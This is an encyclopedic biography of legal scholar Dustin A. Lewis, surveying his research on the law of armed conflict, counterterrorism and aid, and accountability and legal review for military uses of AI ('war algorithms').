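# Dustin A. Lewis: career and work on artificial intelligence and the law of armed conflict

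## Education, early posts and research on armed conflict at Harvard

Dustin A. Lewis researches the international law of war. He is research director of the Harvard Law School Program on International Law and Armed Conflict (PILAC) and an associate senior researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Most legal argument about military AI concerns weapons that choose their own targets. Lewis, usually writing with colleagues, asks more broadly what existing law requires of people and States that hand any part of a war over to software.

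### Basic legal concepts

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, sets binding rules for how the parties to an armed conflict fight and treat people. In *Unrecognized Victims*, Lewis (2009) defined it as the law that protects people who take no part in the fighting, or have stopped taking part, and restricts the means and methods of warfare. Its best-known treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the two Additional Protocols of 1977. A treaty binds only the States that have joined it. Customary law, which forms from general practice that States accept as law, binds all States, but many treaty rules have never gained enough support to become custom.

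The rules also differ with the kind of war. States wrote many rules for international armed conflicts, which are wars between States, and far fewer for non-international ones, in which at least one side is an organized armed group. A separate field, the *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a State may resort to force. Much of Lewis's research identifies people who fall between these legal categories.

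A breach of IHL can make a State answerable, or a person, or both. State responsibility is the body of rules that decide when a State answers internationally for breaching an obligation, and with what consequences. It depends on attribution, which treats the conduct of particular people, such as soldiers, as the conduct of the State. Individual criminal responsibility is a person's own liability for an international crime, such as a war crime, and it requires a guilty state of mind. Lewis gives torture as an example of the difference. The UN Convention Against Torture covers only torture that involves someone acting in an official capacity, because the law between States mostly concerns acts attributable to a State. The war crime of torture, for which the International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals, has no such requirement. The distinction matters when an attack involves software,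 because a strike may breach a State's obligations even if nobody involved had the state of mind needed for a conviction.

An autonomous weapon system is, broadly, a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have not agreed on a definition, so governments may use the term for quite different machines.

### Education and early posts

Lewis graduated from Harvard College in 2005 with a degree in history and earned an LL.M. (master of laws) in human rights and criminal justice from Utrecht University in 2008. That year he was also a visiting professional in the chambers of the International Criminal Court in The Hague.

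*Unrecognized Victims*, which grew out of Lewis's Utrecht thesis, deals with sexual violence against men in armed conflict. He found that treaty drafters had mostly thought of such violence as happening to women and children. He thought prosecutors could act without waiting for better treaties, since existing crimes with broad wording, such as torture or outrages upon personal dignity, could already cover male victims. Comparing international law with domestic law, he found that in countries that criminalize sex between men, male victims of rape by other men have more legal protection in wartime than in peacetime. Lewis wanted a definition of sexual violence that includes attacks on a person's actual, perceived or imputed sexuality because, he reasoned, perpetrators often dominate a man by casting him as homosexual or feminine. He thought enforcement depended partly on the strategic interests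 of powerful States.

By 2009 Lewis was a junior associate at Harvard's Program on Humanitarian Policy and Conflict Research (HPCR), and in 2011 he was a program associate there. The Counterterrorism and Humanitarian Engagement Project's *Dustin A. Lewis* profile lists other early posts, without dates, as a research assistant to Harvey A. Silverglate, a criminal-defense and civil-liberties lawyer, and as a project manager and technical lead at the Berkman Center for Internet & Society and the Harvard Law School Library. At the time of the profile, he was a senior researcher at the law school, where he studied subjects including the counterterrorism clauses that donors write into grants to aid organizations.

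### PILAC, Modirzadeh and Blum

PILAC opened in 2014 with seed funding from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs. Its researchers, many of them law students, do conventional work on treaties and custom and also engage with the governments, UN bodies and organizations that deal with war. According to HLS PILAC's *About PILAC*, the program does no advocacy and takes no institutional positions, though its contributors may voice their own. Naz K. Modirzadeh, its founding director, explained the policy in an interview with Harvard Law School, saying that a law school should rigorously research the law and its practical application and should not campaign for particular outcomes. PILAC's authors do say when they think the law is failing people, but they tend not to recommend a fix.

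Modirzadeh has been Lewis's most regular co-author. She earned her law degree at Harvard in 2002 and is a professor of practice there. According to her biography in the *Expert Briefing* of PHAP, an association of humanitarian professionals, her research covers the intersection of IHL, human rights law and Islamic law. She also writes on counterterrorism and the UN Security Council. She and Lewis published together on aid and terrorism before PILAC was founded.

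Gabriella Blum, the Rita E. Hauser Professor of Human Rights and Humanitarian Law at Harvard, was PILAC's faculty director by 2015, when Medical Xpress (2015) carried an article on the program's study of wartime medical care. She wrote that study with Lewis and Modirzadeh, as well as those on war algorithms, the end of armed conflict and State silence. The study on the end of armed conflict cites two of her earlier works, an article with David Luban on when wars should end and, on AI and robotics, *The Future of Violence*, her book with Benjamin Wittes.

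### Counterterrorism, aid and medical care

Lewis's oldest line of research at Harvard began with aid workers' fear that they might be prosecuted for supporting terrorism. Modirzadeh, Lewis and Bruderlein (2011) examined how the law could lead to such prosecutions in *Humanitarian engagement under counter-terrorism*. (Claude Bruderlein directed HPCR.) Under IHL, an impartial humanitarian body may offer its services to every party to a non-international conflict, including armed groups. An organization that wants to feed people in territory held by such a group has to negotiate with it, and the group may benefit from the arrangement.

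US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give a listed foreign terrorist organization "material support or resources", which covers training, expert advice, personnel and transport. Medicine and religious materials are the only explicit exceptions. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court reasoned that support frees a group's other resources for violence and lends it legitimacy. An aid worker's dealings with an armed group can therefore have a firm basis in IHL and still expose the worker to prosecution in the United States. Modirzadeh and colleagues expected both the humanitarian and the security demands to persist, and suggested that States and aid organizations work out procedures together.

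Eight years later, the Security Council at least implicitly acknowledged the problem. In two 2019 resolutions, it urged States to take into account how counterterrorism measures might affect exclusively humanitarian activities. In *Taking into Account the Potential Effects of Counterterrorism Measures*, Lewis and Modirzadeh (2021) went through the resolutions element by element to work out what a State would need to do this. They identified two sets of preconditions for anticipating such effects and the attributes of a system that could deal with them, including a reach across the whole State and default rules to guide officials.

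Lewis works in the same way on AI, taking a brief legal requirement and listing what must be in place before anyone can meet it. A 2019 post on the *Dustin A. Lewis* page of the International Committee of the Red Cross covers legal reviews, in which States check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. It sets out 16 elements to consider where AI is involved. He was already working this way in his thesis, which divided the crime of persecution into four elements, but there he was following the International Criminal Court's official list, and no such list existed for the 2019 resolutions.

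Modirzadeh and Lewis have also questioned how much their work on aid achieved. In *Humanitarian values in a counterterrorism era* (2021), they wrote that a decade in the field had humbled them. They set out to explain how counterterrorism concerns had come to take priority over the humanitarian imperative, and to examine their own role in the response.

Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2015) found gaps in the special protection that medical care has had in war since 1864. *Medical Care in Armed Conflict* examines whether a State may punish a doctor for treating wounded terrorists, and looks at prosecutions in Colombia, Peru and the United States. The answer depends on which treaties the State has joined and what kind of war it is fighting. Under the First Geneva Convention, in a war between States, nobody may be convicted for having nursed a wounded combatant. The Additional Protocols of 1977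 go further and prohibit any punishment for medical work that complies with medical ethics, whoever the patient is. But the second Protocol, which covers non-international conflicts, applies only above a certain threshold of fighting, and the United States has joined neither Protocol.

US courts have read the statute's exemption for medicine very narrowly, to cover medical substances but not treatment, and a US physician was convicted for volunteering as an on-call doctor for al-Qaeda. Lewis and colleagues noted that, in principle, the statute also applies to a doctor in a Syrian field hospital who dresses the wounds of a man she knows to belong to a listed group. They concluded that some States were probably violating their treaty obligations by prosecuting physicians, while others were curtailing care without clearly violating any obligation. Both findings troubled them, but the second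 is more troubling because better compliance would not solve the problem.

### The end of wars and the meaning of silence

In 2014 many people expected President Obama to end the war in Afghanistan soon. Modirzadeh recalled in the Harvard Law School interview that when PILAC's researchers asked soldiers, scholars and lawyers how anyone would know the war was over, they got different answers: when the last detainee went free, when the shooting stopped, or when the enemy had lost completely. The answer matters because killing an enemy fighter on sight or holding him without trial may be lawful in an armed conflict and a grave wrong outside one.

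Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2017), in *Indefinite War*, found that international law gives too little guidance to settle the matter for many conflicts, above all non-international ones. The main test that international courts have endorsed for those conflicts requires a peaceful settlement, which few of them ever reach. From existing law and scholarship the three drew four rival theories of when such a war ends:

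- as soon as the fighting is no longer intense enough, or the armed group no longer organized enough, to count as an armed conflict;
- when military operations with a view to combat have generally closed;
- when there is no reasonable risk that hostilities will resume;
- when the former enemies reach a peaceful settlement.

They then applied the theories to a current case. In December 2016 the Obama administration maintained that the United States was still in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda because the group had the will and the capacity to launch a strategic attack. That position holds under only some of the four theories. The US power under international law to keep holding certain detainees at Guantánamo Bay depends in part on which theory is right. In keeping with PILAC's policy, they did not choose among the theories. This lets a government lawyer adopt whichever theory suits the client,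 but it also makes clear that the question is unresolved and that someone will have to decide it.

The next joint study, *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law* (2019), concerned the law on going to war. In it, Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum rejected the inference that governments agree with one State's attack on another when most of them say nothing about it. Some scholars draw that inference, more often than not to support a wider right to use force. Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum defined silence as the lack of any publicly discernible response to a legal position, or to conduct that reflects one. They argued that no amount of silence has clear legal force on its own, that only certain forms, which they called "qualified silence", may contribute to a legal effect, and that nobody should presume these forms lightly.

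Their best evidence was the program's catalogue of more than 400 apparent self-defence reports made to the Security Council from 1945 to 2018. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires States to report to the Council when they use force in self-defence. Lewis edited the catalogue, which fourteen research assistants helped to compile, according to the project page for *Quantum of Silence* (2019). The work exposed a problem for the theory of tacit consent, because other governments do not routinely learn that these reports exist and can hardly acquiesce in claims they have never seen. Lewis and colleagues did recommend that States address this gap as a priority. The war-algorithm report of 2016 had come with a similar resource, a summary of what individual States had said about autonomous weapons. Readers can use both to check claims about what States think.

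Lewis has worked on several other subjects in less depth. In *The Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate and International Humanitarian Law*, Lewis, Modirzadeh and Burniske (2020) asked who should have the authority to interpret IHL, while States were debating whether a UN counterterrorism body might assess compliance with it. His United Nations profile (*Mr. Dustin A. Lewis*) mentions a primer for the Security Council's elected members and research on safeguarding the environment in war. He has also helped organize workshops that PILAC convenes with the ICRC and military institutions. One in spring 2022, which included the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, covered urban sieges (Lieber Institute, *Urban Siege Warfare*). Others covered detention at Guantánamo, military activities in outer space and AI in war.

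This research had addressed AI well before those workshops. The full text of *Indefinite War*, published by HLS PILAC, says in its conclusion that advances in AI and robotics might profoundly change notions of war, and cites the three authors' own war-algorithm report. The research on armed conflict also influenced the work on AI. When Lewis and Modirzadeh presented the war-algorithm report to PHAP's audience of aid workers and lawyers, the discussion included possible uses of autonomous technology to guard detainees, treat the wounded and deliver relief. Lewis had worked or would later work on all three subjects without reference to machines.

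## The war-algorithm report and its reception, 2016 to 2017

PILAC's work on AI began with a survey of autonomous systems, accountability and the law of armed conflict. The researchers called their subject "autonomous (weapons) systems", a term that left room for machines with other jobs in war. Blum, Lewis and Modirzadeh (2016) wrote in *Accountability for Algorithmic Autonomy in War*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, that one of them had held an academic exchange in China earlier that year to broaden their approach and get critical feedback on an early analysis. According to the project page for the finished report, *War-Algorithm Accountability* by Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh (2016), PILAC had announced that Lewis and Jiawei He, a junior research fellow, would make the trip.

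### The deadlock over autonomous weapons

States had met in Geneva every year since 2014 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They can add protocols on particular weapons to this 1980 treaty, such as the one that bans permanently blinding lasers. Campaigners wanted a new protocol against "fully autonomous weapons", and in July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics experts called for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. Other commentators, many of them lawyers, replied that the general rules of IHL already govern every weapon and that States were unlikely to agree on a ban.

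In the executive summary on PILAC's website, Lewis and his co-authors found that neither side of the debate had settled what there was to ban or regulate. Some people used "autonomous weapon system" for an automated component of an existing weapon, while others meant a platform that could sense, learn and launch attacks by itself. About two dozen States had endorsed "meaningful human control" without defining it. A lawyer can usually give a provisional opinion on a weapon without knowing its technical details, by finding the relevant rule and applying it to the circumstances. That was not possible here because it was unclear which machines the question covered. Many participants in the debate also knew little about the technology, and governments did not want to share what they knew.

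The three expected that attempts to negotiate binding rules might stall, as similar efforts on cyber warfare had, and so far they have been right. The CCW's members set up a formal group of governmental experts in December 2016, but ten years later they still had no treaty. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the CCW's review conference in November 2026 failed to launch negotiations because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status they left open.

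### The definition and two test cases

Lewis and his co-authors tried to get around the problem by making the algorithm, rather than the weapon, the thing to examine. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem or carrying out a task. Lewis and colleagues call it a war algorithm if it meets three conditions:

- it is "expressed in computer code";
- it is "effectuated through a constructed system";
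- it is "capable of operating in relation to armed conflict".

In Inverse's *War Algorithms Will Save Lives Unless They Kill Us All*, Lewis explained that a "constructed system" is a manufactured platform that can gather information and help make a choice at least partly derived from an algorithm. He also said that the algorithm must be capable of operating in armed conflict but need not be designed for it. In an interview before PHAP's *War algorithms and international law*, a briefing for aid workers and lawyers, he added that by using the term "constructed system", the authors did not have to decide what counts as a robot.

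The Phalanx, a gun system that protects US Navy ships from incoming missiles, easily meets all three conditions. It runs on computer code, it detects missiles and fires at them, and the Navy bought it for war. Christopher Ford, a military professor at the US Naval War College, told Inverse that it could engage four or five missiles in half a second, without an operator looking at each target. Many people would also call the Phalanx an autonomous weapon, so the new term adds little here.

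The definition of a war algorithm is more useful for the K-MAX, an unmanned cargo helicopter that came up at the PHAP briefing. Its navigation software is code, the helicopter acts on the software's output by flying, and an army can use it to supply troops, so the software is a war algorithm. The helicopter attacks nobody and the Geneva talks on weapons would leave it out, but a navigation error could still kill people or send medical supplies to the wrong place.

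A detention program is harder to classify. Suppose software scores prisoners by the danger they pose, and an officer reads the scores before deciding whom to release. The three conditions seem to cover this program, at least if the computer counts as a constructed system. But what the report calls its foundational technological concern is a system's ability to help make and carry out a choice "without further human intervention", and here a human intervenes every time. The definition is therefore broader than the concern behind it, and the report's summary does not say which should decide such a case.

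### Is the definition too broad?

Almost all software meets the third condition. An army can use an ordinary route planner or stock-control program in a war, and the self-driving cars that the report describes could drive through a besieged city. Ford made the objection to Inverse: "The algorithm is just a computer program." He said armed forces had used algorithms for decades, and that they became interesting only with machine learning, when a machine learns for itself what the enemy looks like.

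Lewis and his co-authors chose this broad scope for two reasons. Much of the technology is modular, so engineers can take a component out of a weapon and use it elsewhere, where a rule that covered only weapons might not apply to it. They also thought that autonomy in other wartime functions deserved scrutiny in its own right. In the PHAP interview, Lewis mentioned crowd control in occupied territory, surgery by remote-controlled robot, and software that allocates food, water and shelter. He told Inverse that "war algorithm" was a way to pick out technology that people should examine and consider regulating, not a legal or technical term of art. He left open whether the result should be regulation, a ban or neither.

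This is a good answer to anyone who would study weapons alone, but a weaker one to Ford, because it explains why the concept extends beyond weapons without explaining why it should include stock control. The authors partly conceded his point. They acknowledged that algorithms had helped to intercept missiles for decades, and they narrowed their central concern to technologies that can learn by themselves, whose "choices" people may find hard to anticipate, or that people see as replacing human judgment. These tests are much vaguer than whether something is computer code, so the argument about what counts as autonomous returns as an argument about which war algorithms matter.

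Still, the new starting point has a practical advantage, because two governments that cannot agree whether a machine is autonomous can agree that it runs on software, and can then ask what the software does and which rules apply. Lewis told PHAP that he hoped a focus on the technical ingredients would help to identify what States *can* regulate, and so help them work out what they *should* regulate. A broad category does little harm for that purpose, since belonging to it creates no legal duty. A treaty definition based on the term "war algorithm" would have to be much narrower. The legal scholars Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi later adopted the term in their own work.

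The report raised concerns about the learning systems of 2016. Its main example was AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five that March, a feat many had thought at least a decade away. The report also listed five "stretch problems" from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. These included swarms of cheap autonomous machines and software that could keep replanning air operations faster than an enemy could respond. The list is now mainly useful as a record of what the board thought hard but achievable at the time.

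### Accountability under international law

The authors defined accountability as a duty to answer for the exercise of power over the design, development or use of a war algorithm. They adapted their approach from a committee of the International Law Association that had studied how to hold international organizations to account. Those who might have to answer include governments, programmers, military lawyers and members of armed groups.

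The authors concentrated on international law rather than domestic laws or industry codes, which vary from place to place, because, according to the PILAC summary, it is the only body of norms that purports to be both universal and uniform. That claim needed the "important caveats" they attached to it, because States have joined different treaties. International law also had no branch devoted to war algorithms, and the authors looked for but did not find an emerging rule of customary law specific to autonomous weapons. That left the general rules of IHL and other fields, including human rights law and the law of outer space. They then set out three routes to accountability.

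The first route is State responsibility. Making a claim requires identifying a rule, showing that someone broke it, attributing the breach to a State, addressing any excuse and settling the remedy, which may include reparations. State responsibility can cover any use of software in war, from a missile strike to the treatment of prisoners.

Blum and colleagues named four concepts that some algorithms make harder to apply: attribution, control, foreseeability and reconstructability, which means being able to work out afterwards what happened and why. Attribution may be fairly easy when soldiers deploy a system, but it is harder if the fault lies in code that a private company wrote years earlier for civilian customers. Foreseeability matters because many duties in war are duties to take reasonable care, and a State may say that nobody could have predicted what a learning system did. If investigators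 cannot reconstruct why the software picked out a building, they may struggle to show that anyone broke a rule.

Enforcement of international humanitarian law is weak even where the law is clear. The report's conclusion notes that in December 2015 the parties to the Geneva Conventions failed to agree on a new forum for compliance, and it takes this as a sign that States did not want more scrutiny of their conduct. This problem is unrelated to algorithms, so better software would not fix it.

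The second route is individual criminal responsibility. A court has to establish that someone committed an international crime within its jurisdiction, consider any justification or excuse and, if it convicts, pass sentence. In principle, it could convict a commander who orders an unlawful attack or a programmer who knowingly helps with one. But the authors doubted how well this model suits systems in which many people and a learning program share control. They quoted the Nuremberg tribunal's principle that "men, not … abstract entities" commit international crimes. Software cannot stand trial and, as Rebecca Crootof of Yale Law School told Inverse, nobody can deter an autonomous weapon by threatening to punish it.

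One way a court could go wrong is to find nobody guilty, because each person controlled only a small part of what happened and none had the state of mind that the crime requires. Lawyers call this the accountability gap. Marta Bo defended the idea in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Kevin Jon Heller, who had compared the mistakes of autonomous weapons with those of people. Heller's comparison has some force, since a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian for a fighter will often lack a guilty state of mind too. But a court can at least question the soldier about what he saw.

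Blame may also fall on the wrong person. The report cites the researcher M.C. Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the nearest human operator in a complicated automated system may absorb the blame despite having had little control. A prosecution might then satisfy the public without holding the people who designed or bought the system accountable.

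A State can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, a 2022 article in the Leiden Journal of International Law, treats State and individual responsibility as concurrent and complementary, against scholars who prefer one to the other. Lewis and his co-authors also wanted to keep both, but they noted that either kind is rare in practice and thought the two together were probably not enough.

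For this reason they added a third route, which they called "scrutiny governance". It covers monitoring and regulation from inside or outside an organization, and does not depend on anyone having broken the law. Independent monitors might inspect a system, States might adopt a non-binding code of conduct, or engineers might agree on standards among themselves. Designers might also build legal requirements into the technology, for example by making an algorithm as easy as possible to audit. Such measures can influence developers before anyone is harmed, whereas courts can rarely act that early. A good audit trail would also help the other two routes by helping investigators reconstruct events.

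Its weakness is that most of it depends on cooperation. Armed forces keep their best technology secret, so outside inspection is difficult, and some learning systems are hard for even their developers to explain. The report predicts that social pressure will remain important, at least for governments that respond to it. It also warns that some existing initiatives were poorly informed, and that ideological or commercial interests lay behind many of them. With so little formal regulation, a flawed initiative could still have considerable influence. The report offers no way to tell in advance which codes or campaigns would do more good than harm, and given PILAC's policy against advocacy, it could hardly have endorsed one.

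### Kenneth Anderson's response

Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University who writes on the laws of war, reviewed the report for Lawfare that October. Anderson (2016), in *War-Algorithm Accountability*, called the report one of the most interesting contributions on autonomous weapons he had read in a couple of years. He thought that at 244 pages it was really a book, although the main text was only about 100 pages. Most of the rest was two appendices that set out, country by country, what States had said at the Geneva meetings of 2015 and 2016. Anderson found these so useful that he suggested publishing them separately. He also saw uses for the analysis outside war, in debates over self-driving cars and other dangerous machines that run on opaque software.

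Anderson broadly shared the report's approach to accountability. He wrote that his own views on the law of war might lead him to different legal conclusions, but he did not find that very interesting, since different starting points naturally produce different results. He was more interested in a possible disagreement over how the report used the idea of accountability to bridge the gap between humans and machines. This issue is central to the report, which takes a concept made for people and institutions and applies it to code. But Anderson said he was still thinking the arguments through, and he offered no detailed criticism. His review is good evidence that a specialist took the concept seriously, but much weaker evidence that the concept works. Ford's brief remark to Inverse was a sharper challenge than Anderson's review.

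### The Pentagon's algorithmic-warfare team

In April 2017 the US Department of Defense created an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. A transfer of $70 million was still pending from Congress. Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2017) wrote in *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic-Warfare Team* that the team embodied their core concept. The team was to bring together the algorithm projects of the department's intelligence agencies and offices, and its director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, spoke of later uses in targeting, logistics and communications. The new expert group in Geneva, by contrast, had a mandate limited to weapons.

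The team's first job was to reduce the workload of analysts who watched drone video from Iraq and Syria. It planned three 90-day phases. It would first label data and develop or buy algorithms, then work out what computing power it needed, and finally add the technology to existing intelligence projects.

The report's main point about data labeling was that it may be harmful in this setting. A person in a drone video might be a combatant, a civilian, a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting, or a medic, and under IHL that status largely determines whether anyone may attack him. A wrong label could therefore contribute to an unlawful killing even though the labeling software fires nothing. This is the report's best argument for looking beyond weapons. It also reveals an unresolved problem in the report's definition, because analysts would still stand between the software and any strike,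 and the report's stated concern was with systems that act without further human intervention.

The article repeated a list from the 2016 report of four judgments in IHL that algorithms might be unable to make:

- whether there is "doubt" about a person's status, in which case the attacker must presume that he is a civilian;
- whether the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" in relation to the military advantage;
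- whether an act betrays the enemy's "confidence" in the protection of the law, as when a fighter pretends to surrender in order to kill (lawyers call this perfidy);
- whether the necessities of war "imperatively" demand the destruction of civilian property.

In the conclusion published by PILAC, the authors wrote that nobody had yet authoritatively determined whether algorithms could make such judgments. That wording does not separate the technical question of whether a program can match a good human decision from the legal question of whether its output may replace one. Progress in AI can answer only the technical question. Lewis returned to the legal question years later in his work on cognitive agency, the human mental work that he thinks legal obligations require.

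In 2017 Lewis and colleagues accepted that people also find these judgments hard, but thought the difference was that armed forces can train people beforehand and hold them accountable afterwards, though imperfectly. They thought no one yet knew what training or accountability would mean for a war algorithm. When engineers speak of "training" a model, they mean adjusting it until its output fits a set of examples. A model can fit every example even if no one has checked whether the people who labeled them applied the law correctly.

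## From weapons to wider military uses of AI, 2018 to 2023

In September 2018 the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative awarded Modirzadeh and Lewis $280,000 for two more years of research on war algorithms. They had defined the term in 2016 broadly enough to cover almost any software an army might use. In *AI Initiative Supporting Independent Analysis on the Algorithms of War*, Tim Hwang wrote that most discussion had centered on machine learning in robots and other physical systems for attack, but that the technology would probably have much wider uses. He expected the grant to support research comparing how different regions design and deploy war algorithms, and work on how to test the technology against international law.

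Lewis, then a senior researcher at PILAC, led the research for the project "International Legal and Policy Dimensions of War Algorithms", according to his biography on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In December 2018, PILAC, the ICRC and the US Naval War College's Stockton Center held a workshop at Harvard that led to a series of posts on the same blog. Lewis's post, in March 2019, was about legal reviews of weapons.

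### Sixteen elements for a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a State to conduct a legal review when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. In his 2019 post for the ICRC, Lewis noted that the result of a review is probably not internationally binding. The rule mainly ensures that somebody examines a weapon carefully before it enters service.

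States also disagree about the law that reviewers should apply. The US Department of Defense holds that the Protocol's rule on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities differs from customary law in some details. The United Kingdom was considering whether reviewers must take account of human rights law, which permits much less killing than IHL. Two conscientious governments could therefore review the same weapon and reach opposite results. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, but this did not end the deadlock.

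Lewis did not try to settle these disagreements. He listed 16 things that reviewers might assess when a weapon involves AI, which fall roughly into four groups:

- the human part in decisions (legal agency, intent and knowledge, value judgments);
- the ability to answer for an attack afterwards (attributability, explainability, reconstructability);
- the content of the software (proxies, normative inversion, representations, biases, dependencies);
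- control in service (monitoring, thresholds for deactivation or further review, critical safety features, limits on improvisation, predictive maintenance).

Suppose an army approves a program that analyzes drone video and marks people who may be fighters, leaving an officer to decide whether to attack. Six months later, the supplier retrains the program on footage from a new front and releases the new version.

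A proxy is a measurable feature that software uses in place of a legally relevant one. A camera cannot show whether a man is taking a direct part in hostilities, so the program may look for a long object carried at the shoulder. After retraining, it may rely instead on travel at night along a certain road, which is a much poorer guide. The new version might also cause what Lewis called normative inversion. A program that flags people unless it can identify them as harmless reverses IHL's presumption of civilian status, even if no programmer intended that.

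Reconstructability would mean that investigators could piece together the software's inputs, functions, dependencies and outputs, and establish who adopted them. If the supplier overwrites the old version, an investigator may never learn whether the old or the new version marked a man who died. As a benchmark, Lewis suggested that a court should be able to scrutinize the software's use. Another element reserves value judgments for humans. If the new version ranks possible strikes by a score that already weighs civilian deaths against military advantage, much of that judgment is built into the software, even if an officer still presses the button.

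The most useful element here is the threshold for further review. A State could decide in advance to take the program out of service after any retraining, or any rise in false alarms above the rate found in testing, until it has been reviewed again. Article 36 does not specify when an upgrade makes a weapon "new". A reader who commented on Lewis's post thought that some software upgrades would, so reviews would have to continue throughout a weapon's working life. The same reader put the number of States with a review procedure at only 19. Discussion of these questions continues. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan 2026) examines who must conduct reviews and what they must cover. According to PILAC's project page, Lewis took part in an ICRC exchange in Kyiv in April 2026 on reviewing weapons whose development and modification are decentralized.

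The list is a useful guide to what a reviewer might consider, but it sets no standard for approval. Lewis explicitly took no position on whether the law requires a State to consider any of the elements. A government could work through all 16, find its program biased and hard to reconstruct, and still approve it without clearly breaking a rule that Lewis had identified.

Vestner and Rossi gave more guidance on procedure in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2021). They argued that where AI contributes to targeting, reviewers must also check it against the law on targeting. For unpredictable systems, they proposed verification and validation, the technical checks that engineers generally carry out before lawyers begin their review. Because engineers have to translate the law into specifications that an AI system can use, Vestner and Rossi expected the technical and legal assessments to merge.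 For the drone program, this could mean that lawyers and engineers rerun the same tests together on every version. A later article, *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms: From Cyber Weapons to AI Systems* (2025), draws on reviews of cyber weapons, which also change after approval, for guidance on when software that learns needs another review.

This approach is in tension with one of Lewis's elements, that reviewers should consider keeping IHL's value judgments for people. If engineers can specify a rule completely, nobody needs to exercise judgment in applying it. A joint assessment seems well suited to determining whether software can recognize a tank, but much less suited to determining whether it can tell when civilian deaths would be excessive.

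### Detention, relief, ships and legal advice

By April 2020 Lewis was PILAC's research director. That month, in a post for the international-law blog Opinio Juris, *Why Detention, Humanitarian Services, Maritime Systems, and Legal Advice Merit Greater Attention*, he argued that governments, scholars and the ICRC had neglected four uses of AI in war.

Courts in some countries already use statistical risk scores in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole, and armed forces might adopt similar tools to decide whom to detain and for how long. Critics of the civilian tools worry about the quality of the data and about whether anyone can understand or review the scores. Lewis expected both problems to be worse in a war. The legal tests are also hard to turn into probabilities. In a war between States, a State may intern a protected person only if its security makes this "absolutely necessary",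 and an officer cannot tell from a dangerousness score of 0.8 whether that test is met. The law for non-international conflicts is even less clear, so armed forces have more freedom to copy doubtful domestic models. Lewis later cited reports that Israeli authorities had filtered social-media data to anticipate attacks by Palestinians, leading to more than 200 arrests, though it was not clear that the technology counted as AI. *Outsourcing humanity* (2025), a post on the ICRC's blog, is somewhat more hopeful that AI could improve services to detainees, but argues that humane treatment depends on how people design and use it.

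In humanitarian work, AI might help to forecast needs and decide who should receive aid first. Lewis thought it might also help aid providers to avoid "adverse distinction", the unfair discrimination that several IHL rules prohibit. But this would require representative data, which is hard to collect in peacetime and perhaps impossible in a war. Many developers also work in places like Silicon Valley, far from the people affected. He advised considerable caution without ruling the technology out. Six years later, in *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict*, Lewis and Wiheba (2026) found that multilateral discussions had still paid far less attention to this subject than to military uses.

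At sea, the problem is how to classify vessels that navigate by themselves. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. A vessel without a crew may therefore lack the rights that warships have to pass through certain waters and to fight. If it carries a warhead and can find and attack a target, it might count as a torpedo, and would have to sink or become harmless after a miss. It might also count as a naval mine, although the rules on mines mostly concern how navies use them rather than how they work. The International Court of Justice has indicated that laying enough mines without the coastal State's consent could be an unlawful use of force. Lewis suggested that States might need to agree on a classification before a war made one necessary. Of his four cases, this one best supports looking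 beyond the usual debate, because even a vessel that always picked the right target would be just as hard to classify.

Lewis worried that lawyers giving legal advice might end up merely validating conclusions that software had reached. He quoted a 2015 US appeals court ruling that someone who performs tasks a machine could do entirely "cannot be said to engage in the practice of law". He knew of few, if any, legal advisers on IHL who were rushing to adopt such tools, but he was writing more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. He also noted that several armed forces had long used computer analysis to help them assess proportionality and precautions in attack.

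### Responsibility as a test of lawful use

Writing separate rules for each use of AI in war would take a long time. In the Moscow Journal of International Law, Lewis (2020) proposed a method that could apply to all these uses. He started from the general concepts of State responsibility (attribution, breach, excuses and consequences) and asked what features a use of AI must have before anyone can apply those concepts to it. He called these features "specific attributes".

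Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, for example, requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Lewis drew six attributes from it: the ability to discern each of the four categories, to tell the members of each pair apart, and to direct the operation only against military objectives. He drew ten more from the rule that an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. These include "cancellability" and the ability to judge whether the harm would be excessive. He argued that a use of AI that lacked a necessary attribute would preclude the application of responsibility, and might arguably be impermissible for that reason.

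The method turns broad principles into questions that an engineer can try to answer. But it needs to be applied carefully, because armies routinely and lawfully use ordinary artillery shells, which cannot be recalled after firing. Lewis applied the ten attributes only "where relevant", and most of the argument about a real system would be over which attributes are relevant.

Lewis's next step, that the use is unlawful if no one can be held responsible for it, is more doubtful. States often make their conduct hard to investigate by keeping it secret or keeping poor records, and this does not by itself make the conduct a violation of the rules on attacks. Lewis extrapolated his conclusion from existing provisions, and a government that preferred to read those provisions narrowly could decline to accept it.

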